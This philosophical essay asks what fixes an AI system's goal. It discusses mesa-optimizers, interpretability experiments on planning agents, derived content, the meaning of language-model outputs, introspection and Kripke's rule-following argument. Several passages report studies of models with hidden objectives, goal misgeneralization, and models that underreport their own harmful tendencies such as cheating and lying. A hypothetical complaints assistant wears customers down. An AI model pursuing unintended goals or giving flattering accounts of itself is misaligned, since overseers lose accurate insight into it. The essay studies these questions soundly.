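Suppose two programs steer agents through the corridor with squares s0, s1 and g. The first is a list with two entries, "in s0 move right" and "in s1 move right". The second stores the name of a square, currently g, and searches a model of the corridor for a sequence of moves that ends at that square. Both agents always move right, so an observer would attribute the same goal to both. But if we overwrite the stored g with s0, the second agent goes left from s1. No single entry in the first program's list specifies where the agent should end up.

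According to *functional-role* theories, a state's content depends on what the rest of the system does with it. The stored g represents a goal because the system uses it to separate good outcomes from bad ones, choose moves and end the search when a plan reaches it. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, presents the view as an extension of the idea that a word's meaning is its use, where "use" now includes a symbol's role inside a brain or computer. A state's role includes what it would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. Similarly, a common philosophical account, which Pettit (1998) discusses in *Desire*, defines desire by how it works with belief to produce action, not by any feeling that comes with it.

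A functional-role theory of desire helps with one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, in which the agent hates moving right and always does what it hates most. If a desire is whatever leads an agent to bring something about, then a state that reliably leads the agent to move right can't be a hatred of moving right. Similarly, a programmer could give g the highest score and have the planner maximise the score, or give g the lowest score and have the planner minimise it. On this theory, both programs have the same goal, which is to reach g.

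### Mesa-objectives and behavioural objectives

The best-known version of this idea in AI safety comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer, and if the network it produces is one too, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. The *mesa-objective* is the objective that the network's own search uses. The *behavioural objective* is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the network's behaviour.

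Arguably even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, just as any agent can be given a reward function that rewards whatever it does. But the bottle cap has no mesa-objective, because it doesn't search for anything. It holds water in because a designer searched for an object that would. The two-entry list in the corridor doesn't search either, so it has no mesa-objective.

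Hubinger and colleagues care about the distinction because it affects what happens in new situations. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. If its search scores plans by whether they reach something red, it will ignore blue doors and head for other red objects. Its scoring rule could reveal this before deployment, even though its behaviour in training can't. They expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar surroundings because it computes its actions from that objective. They also acknowledge assuming that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

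There were no known examples of mesa-optimizers in 2019. The best candidate since then is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network was trained with reinforcement learning and has no built-in planner.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's activity, to predict which way an agent would next step onto each square or push a box off it. They then used the patterns the probes had learned to change the agent's plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, they added the pattern for "never step here" along the short route and the pattern for the first step of the long one. When they edited the most effective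 layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they used patterns from random probes. When they instead steered the agent to push a box along a longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Since the agent still solved these levels, the edits had changed its plan but not its goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design makes such plans. Its activity includes *channels*, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. In some channels, a high number at a square means a box there will move in a certain direction. The network first activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend these fragments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while negative signals stop them from running through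 walls or past targets. If a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase it. Where two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information between steps, the rate of solved levels dropped by 57.6%. It dropped by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

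Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The evidence of an inner search is strong, and they found the same mechanisms in four other networks. The objective is harder to identify. Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, and the agent prefers shorter paths, but its path channels don't record length. It takes the path that connects box and target first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. So the preference for short paths steers the agent's plans although no state represents it. A strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition would exclude this preference from the mesa-objective, while a looser functional-role theory could include it.

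### Information that is present but perhaps not used

It is harder to find an internal state that functions as a goal in a language model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on text grids, one step at a time. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly affect its performance, but a useless key did. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

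They then trained a probe on the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two squares off. On the map decoded by the probe, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

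That may be right, but the numbers are weaker than they look. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map fitted its behaviour less well than the real one did. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, which means that even a wrong map will make many mistaken moves look sensible. (Allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal raised the fit above that of the real grid, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.)

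The researchers could also decode some of the agent's plans. A decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time using the agent's internal activity from after it reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activity from before. For plans of five moves or more, the decoder did better with the activity from before reasoning, but it still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

A functional-role theorist needs to know whether the model uses any of this information. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The replacement changed the model's moves only when it covered every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the move. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map didn't change the moves. The researchers leave open whether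 the model uses the map. It might use the map in a way that is too spread out for a small edit to disturb, or the probes might have found information that plays little part in choosing moves.

### Editing the cheese

Small edits worked much better in an earlier experiment on a maze network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the network with the cheese elsewhere, in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, although it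 would be irrelevant to an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals and that the maze influenced which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 32,768 numbers in 128 channels. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. When they set one number in one of these 11 channels to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze instead of to the cheese.

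To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step of the path there. In 13 × 13 mazes this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

They also replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese. The difference was smaller in a test that averaged over every square of 30 mazes, where activity from a maze with the cheese at a random location changed the probabilities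 of moves by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place.

These edits show that the channels steer the network, which a probe can't show. The channels may be closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a goal, though Mini and colleagues call them goal representations. After the edit, the network behaved much as if there were cheese at the new place, and it sometimes ignored that place just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Subtracting the pattern that cheese adds to the network's activity often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. In the corridor program, overwriting g changed the agent's goal. Here the edit may have changed only the network's record of where the cheese is, while the later layers still treated cheese as something to approach.

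Another edit looks more like a change of goal. The researchers computed a pattern from mazes with and without a path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding it made the network more likely to go to the corner, perhaps by raising the corner's priority, but subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to go there.

The edits also leave open what the channels are about. In all three readings below, the network heads for the active spot.

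| What an active spot might mean | Researchers switch it on where there is no cheese | A yellow gem switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheese here" | False | False |
| "Something yellow here" | False | True |
| "Go here" | An instruction, so neither true nor false | An instruction, so neither true nor false |

An edit bypasses the network's input, so it can't show which inputs would normally activate the channel. Researchers have to change what is in the maze to find that out.

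Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced their agents' preference for colour over shape to a colour channel. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background and then gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents were split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, as you would expect if they were looking for the green light that screens use to make yellow. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

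Even if we knew everything that activates a state and everything the state then does, we would still have to decide whether a state activated by a yellow gem misrepresents the gem as cheese or correctly represents it as something yellow. This is the disjunction problem again, and a functional-role theory needs to explain how a state can be wrong.

### What the system would correct itself towards

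Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that a state's content in a given environment is the property that the state would come to track better over time through the system's error correction, "if it is revised at all". Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been better at distinguishing cats from tigers, but she was very likely to learn the difference, so Buckner says her state already meant "cat" and she had made a mistake. A frog that will snap at pellets forever has no content of this kind, although it may have a simpler kind.

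The correction has to come from the system's own predictions. Someone who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects it to quack, so its silence is evidence of the mistake even if nobody corrects them. Buckner sets aside learning in which an outside signal supplies the right answer, because whoever supplies it would then settle what the theory is meant to explain. The source of the error signal therefore matters for AI systems. A language model in its first stage of training predicts the next word and then receives the actual one, which is close to what Buckner has in mind. A person who rates the model's answers is more like the outside signal he sets aside. CoinRun is somewhere in between, since the critic makes predictions that can fail, but the designers' code determines what earns reward.

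It is unclear what Buckner's theory implies once developers freeze a network's weights. The words "if it is revised at all" suggest that we could ask how the network would change if training resumed, but the answer depends on the levels and rewards used. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the wall, so no failed prediction would tie the agent's states to one rather than the other. In levels with displaced coins, the critic's high estimates at the wall would prove wrong, and training would probably tie them to the coin instead. If new code rewarded reaching the left edge, training would favour that. It would be strange if the agent's present goal depended on which of these a developer might choose next. This is less of a problem for beliefs, because the world corrects them, whereas a new reward function can either correct a goal or replace it.

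A note in Buckner's paper supports the opposite conclusion. Buckner thinks that if a system is inherently unable to improve even when given strong evidence of its errors, we shouldn't attribute contents to it that go beyond what it can discriminate at its best. A frozen network seems to fit this description, because the training algorithm is no longer part of it. The CoinRun agent that jumped against the wall forever, with the coin in view behind it, was not correcting its behaviour. On this reading, its state means something like "looks like the end of a level". The same state might have meant more during training, even though freezing the weights doesn't change how the network responds to a given image.

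Language models complicate this, because they can correct themselves within a session although their weights are frozen. So, in a sense, can the Sokoban network, which erases a path when it meets a wall. But that changes only the plan, not what the network counts as a target. Correction tells us about a goal when it changes what the system counts as success. Suppose a coding agent stops working whenever its tests pass. If we show it that the tests miss a bug and it goes back to work, this is some evidence that it was after working code. If it stops anyway, passing the tests is the better description. Buckner doesn't discuss such agents, and this extends the theory from beliefs to goals, but it does suggest an experiment. (The agent might also go back to work just because it takes our remark as a new instruction, so a fair test would let it discover the bug itself.)

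### Goals that no state represents

One objection is that a system can pursue a goal without any state that represents it. The CoinRun agent may have only a habit of pressing right and avoiding obstacles, yet it competently reaches the end of new levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple theory on which desires are just dispositions to act. On that theory, the agent could want to go right whatever its internal states are.

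A functional-role theorist can reply that such an agent has a behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. The distinction is real because an agent with a mesa-objective can behave differently from one without. The trick that made the Sokoban network take the longer path would not have worked on an agent that compared path lengths.

Still, the reply does little to reassure anyone worried about what a system will do, because a habit can be just as harmful as a plan. Failing to find a goal state also doesn't show that none exists, since Mini and colleagues missed part of the cheese-tracking mechanism even in a small network. The theorist could loosen the requirement and count the whole network as representing the goal, but then almost any competent system would qualify, and the view would be hard to distinguish from interpretationism.

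### The same role in different surroundings

The other objection is that the same inner role can be connected to different things. For example, someone could connect the maze network, unchanged, to a robot with software that turns its surroundings into pictures of mazes and draws a piece of cheese wherever there is a person. Given the same pictures, the network would make the same moves as in the game, and each channel would play the same role inside it, but the robot would now look for people.

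If only what happens inside the network counts, its goal is the same in both cases, perhaps to reach whatever looks like this on the screen. In a paper that appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman avoids this conclusion by counting a state's relations to things in the world as part of its role. Block also discusses a two-factor version, in which content has two parts, the inner role and the relation to the world. The inner role is enough to predict the network's moves from its pictures, but not to predict that the robot will approach people.

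Both replies seem to me to work, but they need a way to choose the right relation to the world. The robot's "cheese" channels respond to a pattern of pixels, to the software's drawing of cheese and to a person in the room. The network's training never involved people, so it would favour the first two. The person who connected the robot may have intended the third, and anyone who uses the robot to find people will treat its movements as being about people.

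## The view that people fix the goal, and which people

A line on a subway map stands for a railway because people drew the map and read it that way. Philosophers call such content *derived*, because it comes from people's thoughts and intentions, and some think AI systems get their content the same way. On this view, the robot whose software draws a piece of cheese wherever there is a person has the goal of finding people if its owner intends that.

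If a thing's content derives from how people use or interpret it, its errors are easy to explain. A subway map that leaves out a station is wrong because people use it to show where the stations are. If the designers' intentions fix the CoinRun agent's goal, the goal is to get the coin, and the agent failed when it ran past it. But other people also have a claim to decide what the agent's goal is.

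### Whose reading counts?

Suppose a company trains an assistant to "resolve" customers' complaints, and a shop pays to use it. Nadia writes to the shop about a broken kettle. The assistant replies politely and accurately but never offers a refund, and she eventually gives up. Whether the assistant achieved its goal depends on whether we accept the company's, the shop's or Nadia's reading of "resolve".

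| Whose reading | The goal | Did the assistant achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Fix the customer's problem | No |
| Raters who scored its training conversations | Keep the conversation polite and accurate | Yes |
| The shop | Pay fewer refunds | Yes |
| Nadia | Get her a working kettle or her money back | No |
| English speakers generally | Settle the complaint | No |
| Outside auditors | Get customers to stop writing | Yes |
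| The assistant, when asked | Give customers correct information | Yes |

If a goal is like the purpose of a tool, the developers have a good claim to set it, since they decided what to build. But a large system has many developers, who may want different things, and perhaps none of them thought about customers who give up. The raters shaped what the assistant does through their scores, though nobody asked them to choose its purpose.

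Users can give a tool a new purpose, as people do when they open a paint tin with a screwdriver. But if the shop's reading determines the goal, the same assistant has a different goal in every shop, and may get a new one when the manager changes. Users can also disagree about the goal, as Nadia and the shop do.

The wider language community matters because the company wrote its instruction in English. It can't make "resolve" mean "wear down" by privately deciding that it does. The auditors are in a different position, because their job is to find out what goal the assistant already has. If their reading made it the goal, they could never be mistaken. (An ideal interpreter doesn't have this problem, because no actual person's reading is decisive.)

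### From naming to training

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever compare content to the value of money. A dollar bill's value depends on how people treat it, so nobody can find out why it is valuable by studying its threads. *Externalist* theories hold that content depends partly on things outside a system. Cappelen and Dever want to adapt such theories to AI by removing whatever is peculiar to humans.

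Cappelen and Dever start from Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person as before. The name refers to the person first given it, even if the latest speaker has false beliefs about that person. SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants, has never named anything and has no intention to use "high risk" as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training can take the place of naming. On their account, SmartCredit's output means "high risk" because training scored the program on how well its outputs matched the "high risk" and "low risk" labels that people had given to cases.

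This leaves open how the labels get their content. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels old loan cases and marks three people as high risk by mistake. If the content depends on what Pat meant to mark, SmartCredit's output means "high risk". If it depends on what the cases labelled high risk have in common, the output might mean "high risk, or one of those three people". Suppose Pat also invents some applicants to get more training data. There is no independent fact about whether these applicants are high risk, so their labels record only Pat's opinion.

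To choose between versions of the theory, Cappelen and Dever ask which would let the interpreters gain the most knowledge from the system. They adapt this rule from Timothy Williamson, whose concern was the knowledge of the person being interpreted. Under their rule, what an output means can depend on the users' circumstances. Suppose SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. One version of the theory takes its output to mean "high risk", and another "high risk or a bitcoin speculator". The first may be more informative for a bank that never lends to speculators, and the second for a bank that does. So a new lending policy could change what the same output means. That may be acceptable for a label on a screen, but it seems wrong for a goal, since a system doesn't start pursuing something else just because a bank changes its policy.

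Explaining how SmartCredit applies "high risk" to a particular person requires a further step, for which Cappelen and Dever appeal to functions. Teleosemanticists usually take functions from a history of selection, but Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources without arguing for any of them:

- The designers' purposes. For the complaints assistant, this would be fixing customers' problems.
- Whatever counts as survival for the system, such as doing well enough that the shop keeps paying for it.
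- The purpose of the people and the system taken together, perhaps to handle the shop's complaints cheaply.

Cappelen and Dever also describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until its verdicts often disagree with the original labels. It may have become better than its makers at detecting cancer, found a category that is medically more useful than "cancer", or drifted to a meaningless mixture of blood measurements. They find it plausible that many questions about what such outputs mean have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on what communities of speakers decide as these systems become established.

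### Contents that people lack

People may not have a word, or even a concept, for what an AI system represents. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches for the reason people in some community are dying younger. It classifies certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent weather system as instances of one crucial factor, which matches no human category. A system that writes in English could also have such *alien content*, because it might use English words to express something other than their usual meanings.

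They suggest two ways to deal with this. *Bridging* means finding a human content that resembles or overlaps with the alien one. *Integration* means adding the alien content to our own language. We could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", but we would learn very little about the feature from this definition. A word for the feature itself would be better, though it isn't clear how people could borrow such a word's meaning from a machine.

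Cappelen and Dever argue that whatever gives a state its content has to make sense of the job that content does, such as helping to explain action. This rules out the claim that a pet rock means that it is snowing because of where its quartz crystals are. They compare this to asking what a recession would be in a society without money. A fall in barter could count as one, but everyone needing a haircut couldn't.

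Alien content would also make it harder to give an AI system instructions. We can't tell it never to injure anyone if it has no concept of injury. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking among its own concepts for one whose content depends on facts about human flourishing.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund thinks that some of their examples aren't alien, because an ordinary predicate could describe an unfamiliar disease or a gerrymandered category. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages whose structure differs from ours, either because their sentences aren't made of familiar parts such as names and predicates, or because they have no sentences that could be true or false.

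Eklund believes such languages are possible, mainly because the arguments against them fail. The connection with AI is more speculative. A system that learns by general methods, without a special faculty for language, might invent a language with an unfamiliar structure. But Eklund sees no reason it couldn't also learn English with its actual structure.

The gerrymandered categories that Eklund sets aside are already a problem for goals. If an agent that relies on the green channel has the goal of reaching anything green, yellow or white, no person gave it that goal, because nobody had it in mind.

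### Meaning as use in a community

In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the meaning of words lies in how people use them, and that a rule doesn't determine its own application. Someone who has learned to apply the formula y = x² to numbers below 100 could do something different at 100 and above, and the formula alone wouldn't rule this out. People mostly go on in the same way because they have had similar training and live among others who do so. Even the order "leave the room and don't leave the room" could have a use, if people learned to respond by staying in their seats and thinking about something else.

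Philosophers who apply these ideas to AI conclude that people have an alignment problem with each other, which shared training and culture largely keep under control. Machines don't have this background. A machine told to store as many oranges as possible in a given space might crush them. We could add a rule against crushing, but we would probably forget to rule out something else. These philosophers propose training systems on how people carry out instructions in ordinary situations. On this view, "store the oranges" means doing what people who store oranges would recognise as storing them properly, including things they would never think to mention.

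This explains why the shop can't simply redefine "resolve", but it leaves open which community counts. The Moral Machine experiment (2018) asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid a collision. They broadly agreed on saving people before animals, but cultures differed in, for example, how strongly they preferred to save women. If the local community's practice determines what "drive safely" means, the same car could follow that instruction in one country and fail to follow it in another.

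A community's practice also seems better at fixing what an instruction means than at fixing what goal a machine has. A machine that crushes the oranges has misunderstood or ignored the instruction, but it may still be competently pursuing a goal.

### Outputs without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helps to determine what her words mean, and her listeners' interpretation can't replace it.

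They then argue that language models can't have such intentions. A model splits text into fragments chosen for efficient processing, not for meaning. It uses the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about, and its training rewards predicting the next fragment. But the numbers for "bat" are the same only when the word enters the network. Later layers adjust them to fit the surrounding text, so the network can treat the two kinds of bat differently. This weakens one of their reasons, though it doesn't show that the model intends to refer to either kind.

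Externalists reply that a speaker doesn't need to know much about something to refer to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though it is the only thing she believes about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Language models also get their words from such a community.

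Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any required intention would be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

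If models' outputs have no meaning, we need to explain why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence. A reader can treat the trail as if a competent English speaker had written it, which gives it what they call "ersatz meaning". Lederman and Mahowald prefer to compare the outputs to a photocopy, which has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing.

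Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves the meaning of the original. They imagine a community whose texts look exactly like ours but mean something different. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to meaning. I don't think this should worry someone who believes in derived content. Identical maps could show different islands if different people made and used them, and identical outputs could likewise mean different things in the two communities.

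The argument is about words, but a maze network produces moves, which can serve a goal without meaning anything. The argument matters more when we rely on a model's own words to identify its goal.

### The system as its own interpreter

When someone sincerely says that they want tea, we usually take their word for it. Language models can also describe their own dispositions, and they are sometimes right about ones that training has just given them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. When asked about their attitude to choosing between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

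Such self-descriptions need little retraining. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced them with a very small addition to a model's weights. Adding a single pattern to the model's activity had nearly the same effect. But the patterns for different tasks were independent, which is evidence against a general ability to introspect.

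In a more demanding test, models learn to make choices for fictional characters. In an example from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), "Gregor Samsa" gives certain weights to noise and price when choosing a washing machine. The model sees which choices are correct but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights and then asked their models how much each feature had mattered. They asked in separate conversations, so the models couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the two models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For models without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' answers weren't just common sense about washing machines.

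However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences. The model could then report that fact without observing how it makes decisions, as someone might know their blood type from a medical record.

Models do much worse when they have to predict their ordinary behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on nine kinds of behaviour, including cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, but it sometimes did.

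| What the researchers asked | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| How the model itself would behave, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| How capable AI agents in general would behave, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| How other models would behave, by their own account, given the exact questions | 0.35 |

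A model's description of itself told the researchers nothing they couldn't have learned by asking about AI agents in general. Models also flattered themselves, giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The largest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar could improve some predictions by training a model on a record of its own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before.

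These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a model may be able to report a disposition that fine-tuning has just strengthened without being able to report much about its others. But even a recently trained goal can be hard to elicit. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B and a version trained to have a known hidden objective both gave unreliable answers to 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related behaviour.

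Researchers can train models to report their own behaviour more accurately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that is trained on many models with known behaviours and then gets other models to report theirs, including kinds of behaviour it wasn't trained on. The add-on did better than earlier auditing tools on 56 models with hidden, concerning behaviours. The reports are useful because researchers first trained the add-on on accurate reports of behaviours they already knew about.

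None of this gives a model authority over what its goal is. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* distinguishes between the preferences researchers tried to train into a model, those its choices reveal, and those it reports. A report counts as faithful if it matches the choices, whether or not the training worked as intended. If reports had authority, a mismatch would show that the choices were mistaken. Llama claims that it never gives up a correct answer, but when its choices contradict that claim, nobody would conclude that the choices are mistaken.

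A model's report can still help make itself true. A model that states a plan may then stick to it because the statement is now part of its input. People sometimes settle what they want in a similar way, by saying it aloud. Even then, we have to check what the model does next.

### What a system is for and what it pursues

If designers' intentions fix a system's goal, no system can have a goal that its designers didn't intend. The CoinRun agent would have had the coin as its goal all along and been bad at getting it. Goal misgeneralization would be impossible by definition, yet agents would still skilfully do the wrong thing. The same problem arises if the intentions of raters or users fix the goal instead.

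The best reply is to separate what a system is for from what it pursues. A sheepdog is still for herding sheep when it chases a hare. People's intentions can determine the dog's purpose, but something else determines what it pursues.

A story in *Making AI Intelligible* shows why the difference matters. A programmer trains a system to predict which loans will default. Some defaults cost more than others, so the programmer starts scoring the system by how much money its mistakes lose. It may now make more mistakes about who will default, but fewer expensive ones. Finally, the programmer uses the bank's overall financial health as feedback. Profits rise, but when the chief executive asks what the system looks for in an application, the programmer no longer knows.

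The bank wants loans that will improve its finances, but that isn't what the program looks for in an application. Cappelen and Dever compare the program to a human adviser whom the bank hires for the same job. If the adviser said he looked for loans that would improve the bank's finances, we would think he was holding something back. He must be looking for some other feature of the applications. The bank's goal explains why he looks for that feature, but it isn't the content of the rule he uses.

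Similarly, the CoinRun agent's purpose was to get coins, which explains why training made it go right, but its own goal may still be to go right. The comparison with the adviser is limited, because he presumably also wants to help the bank, while the agent may not have adopted its purpose as a goal. If he found out that his rule had started losing money, he would look for a better one. A program with frozen weights would keep applying the old rule unless it could notice the losses and respond to them.

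This reply makes unintended goals possible again, but it gives up the claim that people's intentions fix a system's goal and says only that they fix the standard by which designers can fault the system. To find out what goal the system pursues, we would have to go back to its history, its behaviour or its inner workings.

Systems that try to work out what people mean are a partial exception. Suppose the complaints assistant isn't sure whether "resolve" includes refunds, so it checks the shop's policy, asks the manager when the policy is unclear, and acts on the answer. The shop's intentions help to determine what the assistant pursues, because it is disposed to find them out and follow them. If the assistant instead keeps politely wearing customers down whatever the manager meant, the shop's intentions determine only what the assistant is for.

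## The view that there is no single right answer

History, interpretation, inner role and people's intentions are rival accounts of what fixes a system's goal. Some philosophers doubt that anything fixes it. Their best-known argument, from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about addition.

### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5 if you want to use "plus" as you always have, because what you meant by it in the past was *quus*:

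x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke imagines a function, quus, that gives the same answer as plus for every sum you have ever done but differs for some others. He admits that it is crazy to suggest you meant quus by "plus", but if the suggestion is false, some fact about you must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022, revised 2026) explains that the sceptic lets you remember your past perfectly and know everything about your own mind and behaviour. The challenge is to say which of these facts makes "plus" mean plus.

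If you say that you learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together, you then have to say what makes "count" mean counting rather than something that works differently for heaps of 57 or more.

The reply that you were always disposed to answer 125 also has several problems. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28, we want to say that she is wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means some other function and has computed it correctly. Kripke also objects more generally that a disposition is a fact about what you will say, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what you should say.

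Goals face the same challenge, because a goal also separates successes from failures. Take a program that plans a route to the right-hand end of any corridor. Its goal might be to reach the right-hand end of corridors up to 10¹⁰⁰ squares long and the left-hand end of longer ones. No computer could store a step-by-step route through the longer ones, so nothing the program does will ever count against this reading. The problem about mistakes already came up in CoinRun, where running past the coin can't be a mistake if an agent's goal is whatever it is disposed to bring about.

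This is more than a shortage of evidence. Asking Alice one more question would have shown whether she likes expensive night flights. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew the agent's whole policy but nothing of its history or inner workings, whereas Kripke's sceptic lets us use all of these facts. If a teleosemanticist points to the code that rewarded the agent for touching coins, the sceptic will ask what makes it a check for coins rather than for coins-until-2050. If we answer that the designers had coins in mind, we face Kripke's original question about what people mean by their words.

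Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models. Models trained on numbers up to a certain length added almost perfectly within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. The researchers examined six ways of building in a better bias. Many helped with longer numbers, some a lot, but none prevented the collapse. The researchers say that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse. That seems wrong, since Kripke's argument would apply just as well to a model that added perfectly at every length anyone tried. The collapse shows a limit on what the models can do, but not whether they were adding and failed, like Smith, or had only learned something that agrees with addition for short numbers.

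W. V. Quine had reached a similar conclusion about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that doesn't help either, because the linguist can adjust the translation of "the same" to suit either reading. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which was right. Similarly, nothing a maze agent does could show that its goal is cheese rather than undetached parts of cheese.

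### Answering the sceptic

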